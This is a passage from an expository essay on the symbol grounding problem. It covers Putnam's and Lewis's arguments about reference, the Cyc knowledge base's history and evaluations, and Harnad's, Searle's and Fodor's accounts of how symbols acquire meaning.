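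The TALLER statements put the three names in strict order, so the store's only symmetry is the one that leaves every symbol in place. Six interpretations still make every statement in the store true. A new statement can rule out a symmetry, because a symmetry rearranges symbols within a fixed list of statements. It can't rule out a permutation of the things in the world, because the meanings of all the symbols change along with the permutation and every statement stays true.

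One could object that the permuted interpretation works only because Ruth happens to be smiling, and that meaning should also cover what would be true if things were different. *The philosophical problem*, a text on grounded definitions of meaning, explains why semantic theories need more than truth in the actual world. "MIT is in Massachusetts" and "Ankara is the capital of Turkey" are both true, but they don't mean the same thing. A common answer identifies a sentence's meaning with the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

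In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam extended the argument to possible worlds with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He invented the words cat* and mat*, whose referents depend on the state of the world:

- If some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees.
- If some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on any tree, cats* are cats and mats* are mats.
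- If no cat is on any mat, cats* are cherries and mats* are quarks.

"A cat* is on a mat*" has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat" in every possible world. If no cat is on a mat, for example, the starred sentence means that a cherry is on a quark, which is also false. Yet in the actual world, where some cherries are on trees, "cat*" refers to cherries.

The mathematician Max Newman had made a closely related point in 1928, and Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits him with anticipating Putnam. Bertrand Russell had suggested that people know the physical world only through its structure, the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman objected that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. For example, anyone can define a relation that links four cups in a circle by listing the pairs. Any four things therefore stand in some relation with the same structure as the cycle of the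 seasons. If we are told only that such a relation exists, and not which relation it is, we learn only how many things there are.

Putnam's opponents held that the world is largely independent of minds and language, that words correspond to things in it, and that even an ideal theory might be radically false. Putnam argued that this view would make reference hopelessly indeterminate. He took this as a reason to reject the view, not as proof that nobody can refer to cats, a point Button (2013) stresses in *The Limits of Realism* because readers often get it wrong. A critic of hand-coded knowledge bases needs only the weaker point that no number of true statements can fix what their symbols refer to.

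### Causes and natural properties

The usual reply is that reference depends on causes. On this view, RUTH stands for Ruth, rather than Tom or the lamp, because meeting Ruth led the programmer to type the name. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* records that Putnam always dismissed such replies as "just more theory". If someone adds a statement that names refer to whatever caused their use, the permutation can reinterpret "refer" and "caused" too, so that the new statement is also true.

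Lewis thought this misunderstood the causal reply, which requires the causes themselves to exist, not just an interpretation that makes a statement about causes true. A programmer can type CONNECTED-TO(SMILES, CAMERA-1) into the HAPPY program, but Putnam's argument applies to that line as to any other. If the programmer instead connects a camera whose output controls when SMILES(x) enters the store, the camera responds to faces whatever anyone takes the symbols to mean.

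A sceptic can keep asking how the words "camera" and "faces" in this explanation got their referents. Lewis admitted that nobody can win this exchange, because each answer consists of more words. But he pointed out that an explanation can be correct even if a sceptic can question it forever. This seems right, at least for engineers, who can check whether SMILES appears in the store when Ruth smiles without first refuting the sceptic.

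Lewis thought that causal theories of reference work less often than philosophers supposed, so he proposed that things and classes with natural boundaries are better candidates for reference. Most of the sets that a permutation can produce are arbitrary collections, but a few group things that really are alike, such as the things made of silver. Naturalness comes in degrees, so the class of metal things is somewhat less natural than the class of silver things, and the class of green things is less natural still. People can still refer to an odd assortment when they have reason to, as Lewis did with an object made up of his coffee, some ink, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. On his account, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making the theory true against giving its symbols natural referents.

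On Lewis's view, cats* are a poor candidate, since whether the word picks out cats or cherries depends on what is growing on trees. But naturalness doesn't favor the seasons over the times of day, because both are natural candidates. The proposal also needs a dense web of statements, since a small store fits many natural subjects. It gives Hayes some support, because statements that couldn't fix referents alone might do so if the world supplied few natural candidates. It is less useful to a designer, because a class isn't easier for a program to detect just because it is natural. The program still needs something that makes its symbol respond to members of the class.

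### How far a few fixed symbols go

The permutation argument works only if every symbol can be reinterpreted at once. If something outside the knowledge base fixes even one symbol, it rules out most of the permutations. Suppose the knowledge base about Ruth, Tom and the lamp has a reliable way of comparing heights, so that TALLER means "taller than". The only permutation that preserves the order of heights is the one that leaves all three in place. Fixing SMILES instead would keep Ruth in place but still allow Tom and the lamp to be swapped.

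Suppose the things in the world are the four seasons, and something fixes R as "is followed by". Only the four permutations that are symmetries of that relation remain possible. Fixing H as "is hotter than" as well leaves only one. Once part of a web is grounded, its structure can therefore do much to fix the meaning of the rest, but it can't ground that first part.

Lewis describes how new words can get their referents from older ones. A detective says that Jack the Ripper is whoever committed certain murders, and the name acquires a referent because the detective's other words already have theirs. New words can also be introduced together, as when the detective decides that a couple committed the murders and calls them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. Sometimes two candidates fit a description equally well, which leaves some uncertainty about the referent, but far less than in Putnam's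 argument. Putnam's problem arises only when someone tries to introduce the entire vocabulary this way, with no older words to build on.

Dictionaries give a rough measure of how much prior vocabulary is needed. The blog post *Steven Harnad* reproduces the abstract of *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), in which Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Stevan Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as graphs, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They repeatedly removed every word that didn't define another word, until no such words were left. The remaining words, which they called the Kernel, made up about 10% of the dictionary.

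The Kernel is full of circular definitions, so they then looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by definition alone. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "large" as "not small", "small" as "not large", and "giant" as "very large person". Ignoring "not", "very" and "person", the Kernel is "large" and "small". A reader who already knows either one can work out the other and then "giant". The set must contain at least one word from every circle of definitions.

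In real dictionaries this smallest set came to about 1% of the words, or about 15% of the Kernel. For a dictionary of 50,000 words, that would be between 500 and 750 words (the two rounded percentages don't quite agree). Every dictionary has a huge number of such sets, all equally small. About three quarters of the Kernel forms a core in which each word leads to every other through definitions. People learn these core words earlier than the rest of the Kernel, but the words are less concrete, so choosing a smallest set isn't simply a matter of picking easy, concrete words.

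The researchers concluded that, in principle, a person would need to connect only one of these smallest sets to the world through the senses. In practice, a dictionary definition of "violin" helps someone who has seen other instruments, but it probably wouldn't let them pick out a violin from a row of violas. The calculation also assumes that the reader already understands sentences. A program that had grounded the right 500 words would still need a way to use definitions to recognise things.

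### The encyclopaedia in Linear A

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong presents grounding as a practical learning problem. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete that nobody can read, and a short bilingual text with the same passages in Linear A and English. The encyclopaedia contains far more information than the bilingual text, but is almost useless without it. With both, a reader can recover the encyclopaedia's facts.

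Armstrong compares the encyclopaedia with a book of random marks that contains as much information in the statistical sense. Somebody could write a key that turned the marks into true statements about the world, but the key itself would have to contain all those facts. The encyclopaedia needs only a short key because its author knew the world and recorded how things in it are related. Its structure therefore carries something that the random book lacks, even when nobody can read either book.

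He also describes how structure can be evidence of what a word refers to. Suppose a translator suspects that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. (The philosopher W. V. Quine used "gavagai" as an example of a word that an outsider could never translate with certainty.) If the texts almost always mention snark along with gavagai, gavagai is probably a rabbit. If they almost never do, it is more likely to be a meal. To use made-up numbers, suppose the two readings start out equally likely, and that fur comes up in 90% of passages about rabbits and 2% of passages about meals. A single passage that mentions both words then makes the rabbit reading 45 times as likely as the meal reading.

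The calculation relies on the guess that snark means fur. If it meant steam, the same passage would favour the meal. So the texts support two pairs of translations, rabbit with fur or meal with steam, and the translator needs something else to decide between them. More text would rule out most combinations, because more words would have to fit. But some differences might never show up. Armstrong notes that a person who has seen only white rabbits might use "gavagai" for white rabbits, or use it for all rabbits and believe that all rabbits are white. That person would behave the same way until a brown rabbit appeared.

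A commenter replied that a large enough body of Linear A could be deciphered without a bilingual text, because the encyclopaedia describes the same world its readers live in. A reader could look for the assignment of meanings under which the whole encyclopaedia made sense. This is the same hope Hayes had, except that the reader already knows a great deal about the world.

### Matching words and pictures without a key

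Experiments with neural networks have tested something close to the commenter's claim. An embedding represents a word or picture as a list of numbers, arranged so that similar items have similar lists. The individual numbers are as arbitrary as symbol names. Training the same method twice on the same text from different random starting points gives "cat" two different lists. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the information lies in how "cat" relates to everything else.

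A researcher can therefore try to match words to pictures by comparing only the relations within each set. Suppose a text model gives similarities of 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.1 for cat and van, and 0.3 for dog and van. An image model gives 0.3 for pictures 1 and 2, 0.7 for pictures 1 and 3, and 0.1 for pictures 2 and 3. For each of the six ways to pair the words with the pictures, the researcher squares the difference between each word similarity and the corresponding picture similarity, then adds the squares. Pairing cat with picture 3, dog with picture 1 and van with picture 2 gives the lowest total, 0.01. Swapping cat and dog raises it to 0.09. If cats and dogs were equally similar to vans in both models, those two pairings would tie, for the same reason that nobody can tell SMILES from LAUGHS in the HAPPY program.

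Ramidi and Scharp describe two experiments of this kind. Aho and colleagues gave a program known pairs of words and images, then asked it to match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs. On a small set with ten categories, they could check every possible matching and reached up to 100% accuracy. They then built a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, without giving it any labelled examples. It classified 51.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

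These results are striking for a method that uses no translations, but the tests were easy in one respect, because each collection had only ten categories and the word list already matched the categories in the pictures. A translator of Linear A wouldn't know which English words to consider. The classifier also got almost half the photographs wrong. Elsewhere, the shared structure can be real but weak. In a study by He and colleagues, similarities between word embeddings correlated with similarities between people's brain responses to the same words at only about 0.09 for the better of two embedding methods.

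None of this refutes Putnam. A successful match shows that a word and a group of pictures occupy corresponding positions. If English text were matched to French text instead, a permutation could reinterpret both languages together, so that "cat" and "chat" each referred to cherries, and the match would be just as good. Matching words to photographs does more, but only because the photographs were taken with cats in front of the camera. The match extends that connection with cats to the word. The researchers also choose among ten ordinary categories using ordinary similarities. They never consider interpretations like cat*, so the method starts with much the same restriction that Lewis wanted the world to provide.

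It is also unclear how far the shared structure extends. Some researchers believe that different models are converging on the structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp think the evidence doesn't justify this, because the structure might instead come from the embedding methods, the way human brains process information, or the conditions of human life on Earth. People chose what to photograph and write about, and presumably they chose many of the same things.

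A large hand-coded knowledge base might benefit from this common origin, since people also write its statements. If its structure resembled that of ordinary text or photographs, researchers could perhaps start with a few symbols whose meanings are already fixed and match the rest to words or pictures that already have referents. The HAPPY program is far too small and symmetrical for this method to work.

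## Cyc as a test of writing common sense by hand

Patrick Hayes wanted a web of facts dense enough to fix the meaning of its symbols, but his committee never met to write it. Cyc (short for "encyclopedia") is the closest anyone has come. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and led it until his death in 2023. He set out to write down in logic the everyday knowledge that people expect even a stranger to have.

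Lenat had watched his own programs, including EURISKO, make promising discoveries and then run out of new ones, and his colleagues' language programs and robots kept failing because they lacked ordinary knowledge. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat*, a 2021 interview, he compares such programs to a dog that fetches the newspaper without knowing what a newspaper is. According to a magazine profile quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, he thought Cyc would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of succeeding.

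### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Cyc's basic symbols are constants, which name individuals, kinds and relations. Its logical language, CycL, combines them into assertions. CycL splits the ambiguous IS-A link in two: "isa" puts an individual into a kind, and "genls" puts one kind inside another. In simplified CycL:

```
(isa Bullwinkle Moose)
(isa MickeyMouse Mouse)
(genls Moose Mammal)
(genls Mouse Mammal)
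```

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how Cyc can work out that Bullwinkle the moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. A list of facts about pairs of individuals would need more than 10²⁰ entries. Rules about pairs of kinds, such as "no moose is a mouse", would take fewer entries, but 10,000 common kinds of living thing still make about 100 million pairs (half that if order doesn't matter). The Cyc team instead gave the system the Linnaean classification and added a single rule that any two biological groups are presumed to have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

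1. Cyc looks for a chain of genls links leading from Moose up to Mouse, or from Mouse up to Moose, and finds none. (Both lead up to Mammal, but that doesn't count.)
2. The rule then gives the presumption that no moose is a mouse.
3. Bullwinkle is a moose, so he isn't a mouse. Mickey is a mouse, so he isn't Bullwinkle.

Because the first step depends on failing to find something, a new link could overturn the conclusion. Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default, so Cyc collects arguments for and against an answer and uses further rules to choose between them. If Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home. If he also lives in Vitoria, and most people there speak Basque (as Lenat and Marcus suppose), Cyc prefers the more specific argument, that he speaks Basque.

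Outright contradictions are more dangerous. In ordinary logic, any statement Q follows from a knowledge base that contains both P and not-P, because P implies "P or Q", which together with not-P implies Q. Lenat said it took his team about five years to accept that they could not keep the whole knowledge base consistent. They divided it into microtheories, which are contexts within which assertions hold. For example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars microtheory but not in the real-world one. Microtheories also reduce repetition. A microtheory can inherit assertions from more general ones, so facts that hold throughout Texas don't have to be restated for Austin, and assertions in the microtheory for 2023 don't have to mention the year.

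By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories, and somebody has to decide where each new assertion belongs. *Usability of Upper Level Ontologies* (Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, 2010), which studied a version of Cyc for researchers, found that this could easily take a trained person several minutes.

### Whether a parent is smiling

Lenat and Marcus's longer example, which closely resembles the HAPPY program, is about whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc's procedure assumes that the person is not smiling and uses six rules of thumb to look for a contradiction. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so the parent loves her. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy. Happy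 people smile, which contradicts the assumption.

This is a much better theory of happiness than the HAPPY program's single rule. It gives causes of happiness as well as a sign of it, and it would be hard to reinterpret as a theory of slippery roads. But the renaming and permutation arguments still apply. Cyc also never has to recognise a parent, a child or a step, because somebody has typed in a description of the scene.

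The rules have exceptions too. If each of the six held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the argument would hold about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and at 99% per step those would hold only 37% of the time. The real figures should be better, because many steps, such as the one from "daughter" to "child", have almost no exceptions. Cyc can't calculate them, because a rule marked "true by default" doesn't record how often it is true. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of statements that are only usually true can go wrong, and they suggest checking Cyc's conclusions against what people actually write.

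### Forty years of entry

In 1984 Lenat asked about half a dozen people, including Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, how many rules it would take to capture common sense. They used different methods and all arrived at roughly a million. One multiplied the number of statements in a short encyclopaedia article about grebes by the number of articles. Another assumed that a person can store perhaps one item in long-term memory every 30 seconds, and counted up to age ten. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to seven million, so either the calculation was looser than Lenat remembered or this colleague's estimate was more accurate than the others. Writing a million rules would take one person one or two centuries.

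To find the rules, the team looked at what writers leave out. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "head" were "roof", "its" would refer to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. Cyc's staff, whom Lenat called ontologists, would generalise the fact about horses to "animals have heads", then add that a thing with a head normally has only one and that a horse keeps the same head for life.

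Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms after 100 person-years of work. A million axioms was the original estimate of what Cyc would need, but by then Lenat had concluded that it needed tens of millions. Cyc had that many by 2023, after 2,000 person-years. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes a retrospective by Yuxi Liu that puts the total at about 30 million assertions and the cost at about $200 million, or nearly $7 per assertion.

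These figures can be used to check whether the work got easier. The team produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that, a 50% improvement, which is much less than Lenat had been counting on. The comparison is crude, because an assertion isn't a fixed unit and some of the labour went into software. The later average also includes a faster period after about 2015, when much of the new material concerned particular customers' businesses.

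### What Lenat expected

Lenat thought that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn very little. He planned to "prime the pump" by hand-coding knowledge until the base was large enough for Cyc to read, ask questions as a student does, and eventually do experiments. He did not start with reading because writers rarely state common sense. Lenat said that an online search finds more mentions of water flowing uphill than downhill, because people use the first as a figure of speech.

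Lenat's target dates for Cyc kept moving. Around 1990 he expected it to be ready to learn mainly by reading in about 1995. In 2001 he predicted that the public would help it reach 100 million assertions by 2007. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered Cyc's move into commercial work, including a system to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for studies. In 2021 Lenat said that Cyc was ready to learn for itself, and that this learning might supply either the last 2% or the last 99% of what it needed. In 2023 staff were still checking every axiom by hand before adding it, and Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc's grasp of English was often not good enough.

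Lenat's view of meaning explains why he thought the knowledge base should come first. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described understanding as ground with more ground beneath it, so that a person who understands an answer can reply to "why?" many times before giving up. This is a reasonable account of justification, but each layer consists of more assertions, so it doesn't explain what connects any of them to the world. In 1991, Lenat and fellow AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum had argued that a body was neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding a knowledge base. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus required only that an AI be embodied "sufficiently", which for many applications means hardly at all. They also granted that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A logical language built to match English would presumably have the same gap, and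 recognising cats is a large part of what people would expect from a grounded CAT symbol.

### Objections from Smith and McDermott

Brian Cantwell Smith (1991) answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. An encyclopaedia's text has meaning only because people interpret it, whereas a person's thoughts have meaning without a reader. Smith held that a system's representations get meaning of their own from how the system uses them while taking part in the situations they are about. For instance, a note that a meeting starts at four guides somebody only if they can tell when it is four. On this view, adding articles improves an encyclopaedia but does not bring it closer to understanding its contents.

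Lenat could reply that some participation is easy to achieve. A computer has a clock, and Cyc's answers about the Cleveland Clinic's patients change when the patients' records change, so its symbols are connected to something outside the knowledge base. But the connection depends on people who examined the patients and filled in the records, so Smith's objection still applies to most of what Cyc contains.

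Drew McDermott's *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) criticises the whole approach of writing down knowledge before writing the programs that use it, an approach he had once shared. This order makes sense if deduction settles what follows from each statement, because the writers can then judge their axioms without running a program. McDermott argued that much useful thinking isn't deduction. When someone walks in dripping wet, people guess that it is raining, although nothing they know implies it. Without a program that makes such guesses, the writers can't tell whether their axioms are the right ones.

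Cyc can make guesses of this kind. Lenat described a tool that helps when an expert corrects one of Cyc's answers. It lists, say, seven plausible assumptions that would each have led to the right answer, and the expert picks the true one. But Cyc's development also supports McDermott. Its designers separated what the system contains from how it reasons, and in principle a general theorem prover could work on any assertion. In practice they kept adding special-purpose reasoners, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them stores in advance every place that contains Austin, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following dozens of links. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long route and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. Meanwhile, the general prover had timed out on over a million queries in a row.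 The team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect Lenat reported was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

### Outside tests

Few outsiders have tested Cyc and published the results. The clearest comparison is *Project Halo* (2004), by Noah Friedland and colleagues, funded by a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Cycorp, the company Lenat had founded to continue Cyc, and two rival teams each formalised the same 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. Their systems then answered questions the teams had not seen, and chemists graded the answers and explanations. All three systems performed at about the level of the median human candidate, and Cyc scored lowest. The work cost roughly $10,000 a page. Cyc's large store of common sense gave it no visible advantage, though exam chemistry may not require much common sense.

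There seems to be no comparable test of common sense itself. Lenat often cited puzzles like the one about the horse and the barn as a test of understanding, but Cycorp never published a score on the standard collections of them. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, and that several organisations had run evaluations but kept the results private. Marcus still thought enough of the approach to write the 2023 paper with Lenat. Lenat gave a more favourable figure in 2019, when he said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the Cleveland Clinic's questions had been there before the project began. If so, hand-written knowledge carries over well to new tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the answers needed that knowledge, or whether a simpler database would have done as well.

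### Joining Cyc to language models

By 2023, language models had learned a great deal from reading, as Lenat had wanted Cyc to do. Lenat and Marcus didn't accept that this amounted to understanding. They reported that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Current models are unlikely to make that mistake, but Lenat and Marcus's wider complaint, that a model can't reliably trace an answer to its sources, doesn't depend on this example.

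They proposed joining the two kinds of system. Cyc would check a model's claims and supply chains of reasons for them. It would also generate training material from millions of truths too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. Models would translate English into CycL, which was the step holding Cyc back. The Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Like a wishful mnemonic, the result looked nearly right at first but didn't have the intended meaning. It said that the date touched the object, and several relation names were wrong.

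To address such errors, the paper proposes starting with Cyc's own assertions, which Cyc can already turn from CycL into stiff but passable English. A model would translate that English back into CycL, and its output would be corrected against the original assertion. Cyc's tens of millions of assertions would provide many corrected examples, but all of them would start from sentences that fit CycL, and ordinary writing is full of irony and metaphor. The paper gives no results from a combined system.

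Later assessments have mostly been unfavourable. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) also treats language models as untrustworthy, but seeks an alternative to Cyc for the reasoning, describing Cyc as proprietary and complex. It suggests that Cyc may have had so little influence on other researchers because it was closed. Liu's retrospective, as Tsai quotes it, says that the project failed. Wolfram's *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) is more favourable, calling the project a magnificent experiment that showed the need for more than logic. Wolfram sells a rival way of encoding knowledge, and he never managed to use Cyc himself.

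### Four explanations for Cyc's limits

"Failed" covers several possible faults, and they would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Missing grounding | Cyc does well when a person puts the question into CycL, and badly when software has to apply the same symbols to text, pictures or measurements. | Cycorp reported in 2006 that a system for gathering facts from text got about half of them right. Nobody has published both results for the same questions. |
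| Cost of entry | Most failures come from an assertion that nobody had entered, and older copies of Cyc do worse on the same questions. | Totals for assertions, labour and money, but no scores for older copies. |
| Slow inference | Failures turn into right answers when Cyc has more time. | Over a million time-outs of the general prover, with no count of the answers lost. |
| Exceptions to rules | Cyc gives wrong answers, as opposed to none, and more of them as its arguments get longer. | Anecdotes. Cyc once concluded that a melted bronze statue was still a statue, because bronze stays bronze. |

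Slow inference is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because Cyc did time out. The time-outs rule out using one general inference method for everything, but they don't show that lack of time kept Cyc from reading.

Lenat's own account, at least until 2016, best fits the explanation that Cyc needed a large stock of assertions before it could learn by itself. After that, the explanation is harder to defend. If he was right that the common-sense base was nearly complete, a shortage of assertions can't explain why Cyc still wasn't learning by itself, and if he was wrong, nobody knows how many more it needed. Language models also make the original argument harder to maintain, because they have learned from text to answer questions like the one about the wet roof without starting from any hand-written assertions. Someone who denies that they understand the answer still has to explain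 why a program needed millions of assertions before it could start learning.

Cyc's record provides the least evidence about grounding, because people typed in the facts and, in the Cleveland Clinic's system, also chose among Cyc's readings of their questions. Even if that system had earned a perfect score, its symbols could still have had meaning only through the people interpreting them. A fairer test would give Cyc the same questions twice, once in CycL written by an expert and once as plain English or a photograph, and record whether each failure came from a misapplied symbol, a missing assertion, a time-out or a bad rule. Cycorp could also run the CycL versions on copies of the knowledge base from 1995 and 2005, if it has kept them.

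## What connects a symbol to the world

Cyc's record can't show what its symbols would mean without the people who use it. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave this question its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which asks how the interpretation of a symbol system could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Parasitic meaning is borrowed meaning. A person's thoughts have intrinsic meaning, whether or not anyone else interprets them.

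Harnad took his definition of a symbol system from earlier work on computation. It has eight parts:

1. The system has arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. It manipulates them according to explicit rules.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules apply to tokens because of their shape, whatever they mean.
5. The manipulation consists of combining and recombining tokens.
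6. Some tokens are primitive.
7. Others are strings built from the primitive ones.
8. People can systematically interpret the whole system, including its rules, as being about something.

The HAPPY program meets all eight conditions. Its rule about smiling and laughing is a line of tokens in the store, and an English speaker can interpret every line consistently. A thermostat doesn't qualify because the rule people might use to describe it, "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", isn't written down inside it. Harnad wanted to exclude such cases because people can describe almost anything as following a rule. His eighth condition requires only that somebody could interpret the system.

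The philosopher John Searle had illustrated the difficulty in 1980 with his Chinese Room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing by hand everything a Chinese-speaking computer does. He receives Chinese symbols, follows rules that mention only their shapes, and sends out replies indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that a computer can't understand Chinese just by running such a program. Many people have objected that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, accepts the objection but thinks we still have to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols doesn't.

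Harnad's own example was a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from it looks up one string of unknown characters, finds another, looks that one up, and never reaches anything they understand. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for an adult learning a second language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, because they already have a language and know a good deal about the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic mind would be in the same position as a first-language learner. He added that having all of Chinese literature and every Chinese computer program would not help the learner. This claim matters more now that companies train language models on comparable amounts of text.

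Supporters of symbolic AI usually replied that a program's symbols acquire meaning once somebody connects the program to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this left nearly all the work undone, because picking out horses from everything else in view is a large part of what a mind does. He also blamed missing grounding for a familiar failure in AI, in which a program describes a scene sensibly but turns out not to know that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. Cyc's staff would have typed in the missing fact, but in Harnad's view that would only have linked ungrounded symbols to more ungrounded symbols.

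### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad proposed building symbols up from the senses. He began by distinguishing discriminating, which is seeing that things differ and roughly how much, from identifying, which is naming them correctly. People can discriminate between two unfamiliar beetles without being able to identify either.

The system discriminates between objects using iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. A horse casts a different shape on the retina from every angle, and each shape produces its own icon. The system compares two horses by laying one icon over the other and measuring the mismatch. It can't identify a horse this way, because horse icons are endless in number and blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys.

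To identify a horse, the system needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things the system might mistake for horses. Evolution may supply a few of the detectors for these features, but the system has to learn most of them. Harnad suggested using a neural network that receives icons, produces names, and adjusts its connections based on feedback about the correct name.

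"Horse" is now a response that the system reliably gives to horses. Harnad didn't yet count it as a full symbol, because a set of labels can't express a statement. The system must also be able to combine names, as in his example of the zebra:

1. The system has learned to identify horses, and "horse" names that category.
2. It has learned to identify stripes, and "stripes" names them.
3. It receives the definition "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

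With this definition, a system could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the two names in its definition, and Harnad thought a system could build the rest of a language by combining names in this way.

Defining a zebra as a horse with stripes has the same form as the rule for HAPPY and a similar weakness, since a horse in a striped blanket satisfies it. If the system detects horses and stripes perfectly, this is a specification failure, so a definition can be wrong even when every word in it is well grounded. Harnad could reply that the system only has to separate zebras from things it is likely to meet, and that horses in striped blankets are rare on the savannah, but then the definition is good enough only in places like the savannah.

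Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise a different objection in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Harnad connects symbols to icons, but icons are also inside the system, so this doesn't explain how an icon comes to be about a horse. Harnad accepted that an icon has no more meaning of its own than the image in a camera. He relied on the causal chain from the horse to the icon, and on behaviour. He counted the meaning of a system's symbols as intrinsic if the system met his eight conditions and could discriminate, identify and describe everything the symbols referred to. He admitted that this wouldn't guarantee any subjective experience of meaning, but thought nobody could hope to get closer.

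### What would count as a solution

Harnad's network needs feedback from somebody who already knows the names. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposed solutions in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) and ruled out such help. They required a solution to have "zero semantical commitment", which means that nobody may build meanings into the system in advance or supply them from outside because they already understand the symbols. The system may have other capacities and resources of its own. They examined eight strategies and concluded that all of them broke this condition.

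They later offered their own solution, in which a simple robot's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that go with its actions, such as following a wall. The robot has no goals through which anyone could have supplied meaning. Müller replied that if the robot has no goals, it can't succeed or fail at anything, and its internal states seem no more meaningful than a sunflower's turning towards the sun. If it does have goals, they were either built in or supplied, which breaks the condition. His argument rests on the idea that a symbol has correct and incorrect uses, and that nothing is incorrect for a system that isn't trying to do anything.

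Müller concludes that nobody can meet the condition. The condition also seems to exclude the clearest cases of successful grounding. Animals that signal to one another about food are born wanting food, and a child learns "cat" partly from adults who already know the word. If human language doesn't meet the condition, we can learn little about a machine from its failure to meet it.

In 2008 the AI researcher Luc Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. His evidence came from robots with bodies, sensors and pattern recognition, which develop networks linking objects, concepts and symbols as they communicate with one another. Nobody intervenes once an experiment starts. Müller explains that a philosopher would object that programmers chose the settings that make the robots succeed and decided what counts as successful communication. On this view, a model of communication may not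 produce meaning, just as a model of lactation doesn't produce milk.

Müller separates two problems, borrowing a distinction that the philosopher David Chalmers drew for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding something. Steels's robots are progress on the easy problem but not on the hard one. Müller thinks only the easy problem is urgent, which seems right for anyone deciding whether to rely on a machine. For example, the early-warning station at Thule mistook the moon for missiles, and experiencing an understanding of the word "missile" would not have made it safer.

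### How a symbol can be wrong

Even the easy problem requires explaining what counts as a mistake. Suppose a detector enters the symbol HORSE whenever a horse walks past, and also for some cows in poor light. If HORSE means whatever makes the detector enter it, then it means "horse or cow in poor light", and the detector has never made a mistake, even though most people would say it gets the cows wrong.

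A simple causal theory holds that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. If cows in poor light reliably cause HORSE, as horses do, then HORSE means "horse or cow in poor light" and is true of those cows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted meaning. The theory can explain away any other apparent error in the same way, so it leaves no room for error. This is a serious fault, because a state must be able to misrepresent things to represent them.

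Fodor's answer was that cows trigger the symbol HORSE only because horses do, and that horses would still trigger it if cows did not. This is plausible for a person who knows what horses are and mistakes a cow for one, but less plausible for a detector that responds to large four-legged outlines, because both animals set it off in the same way.

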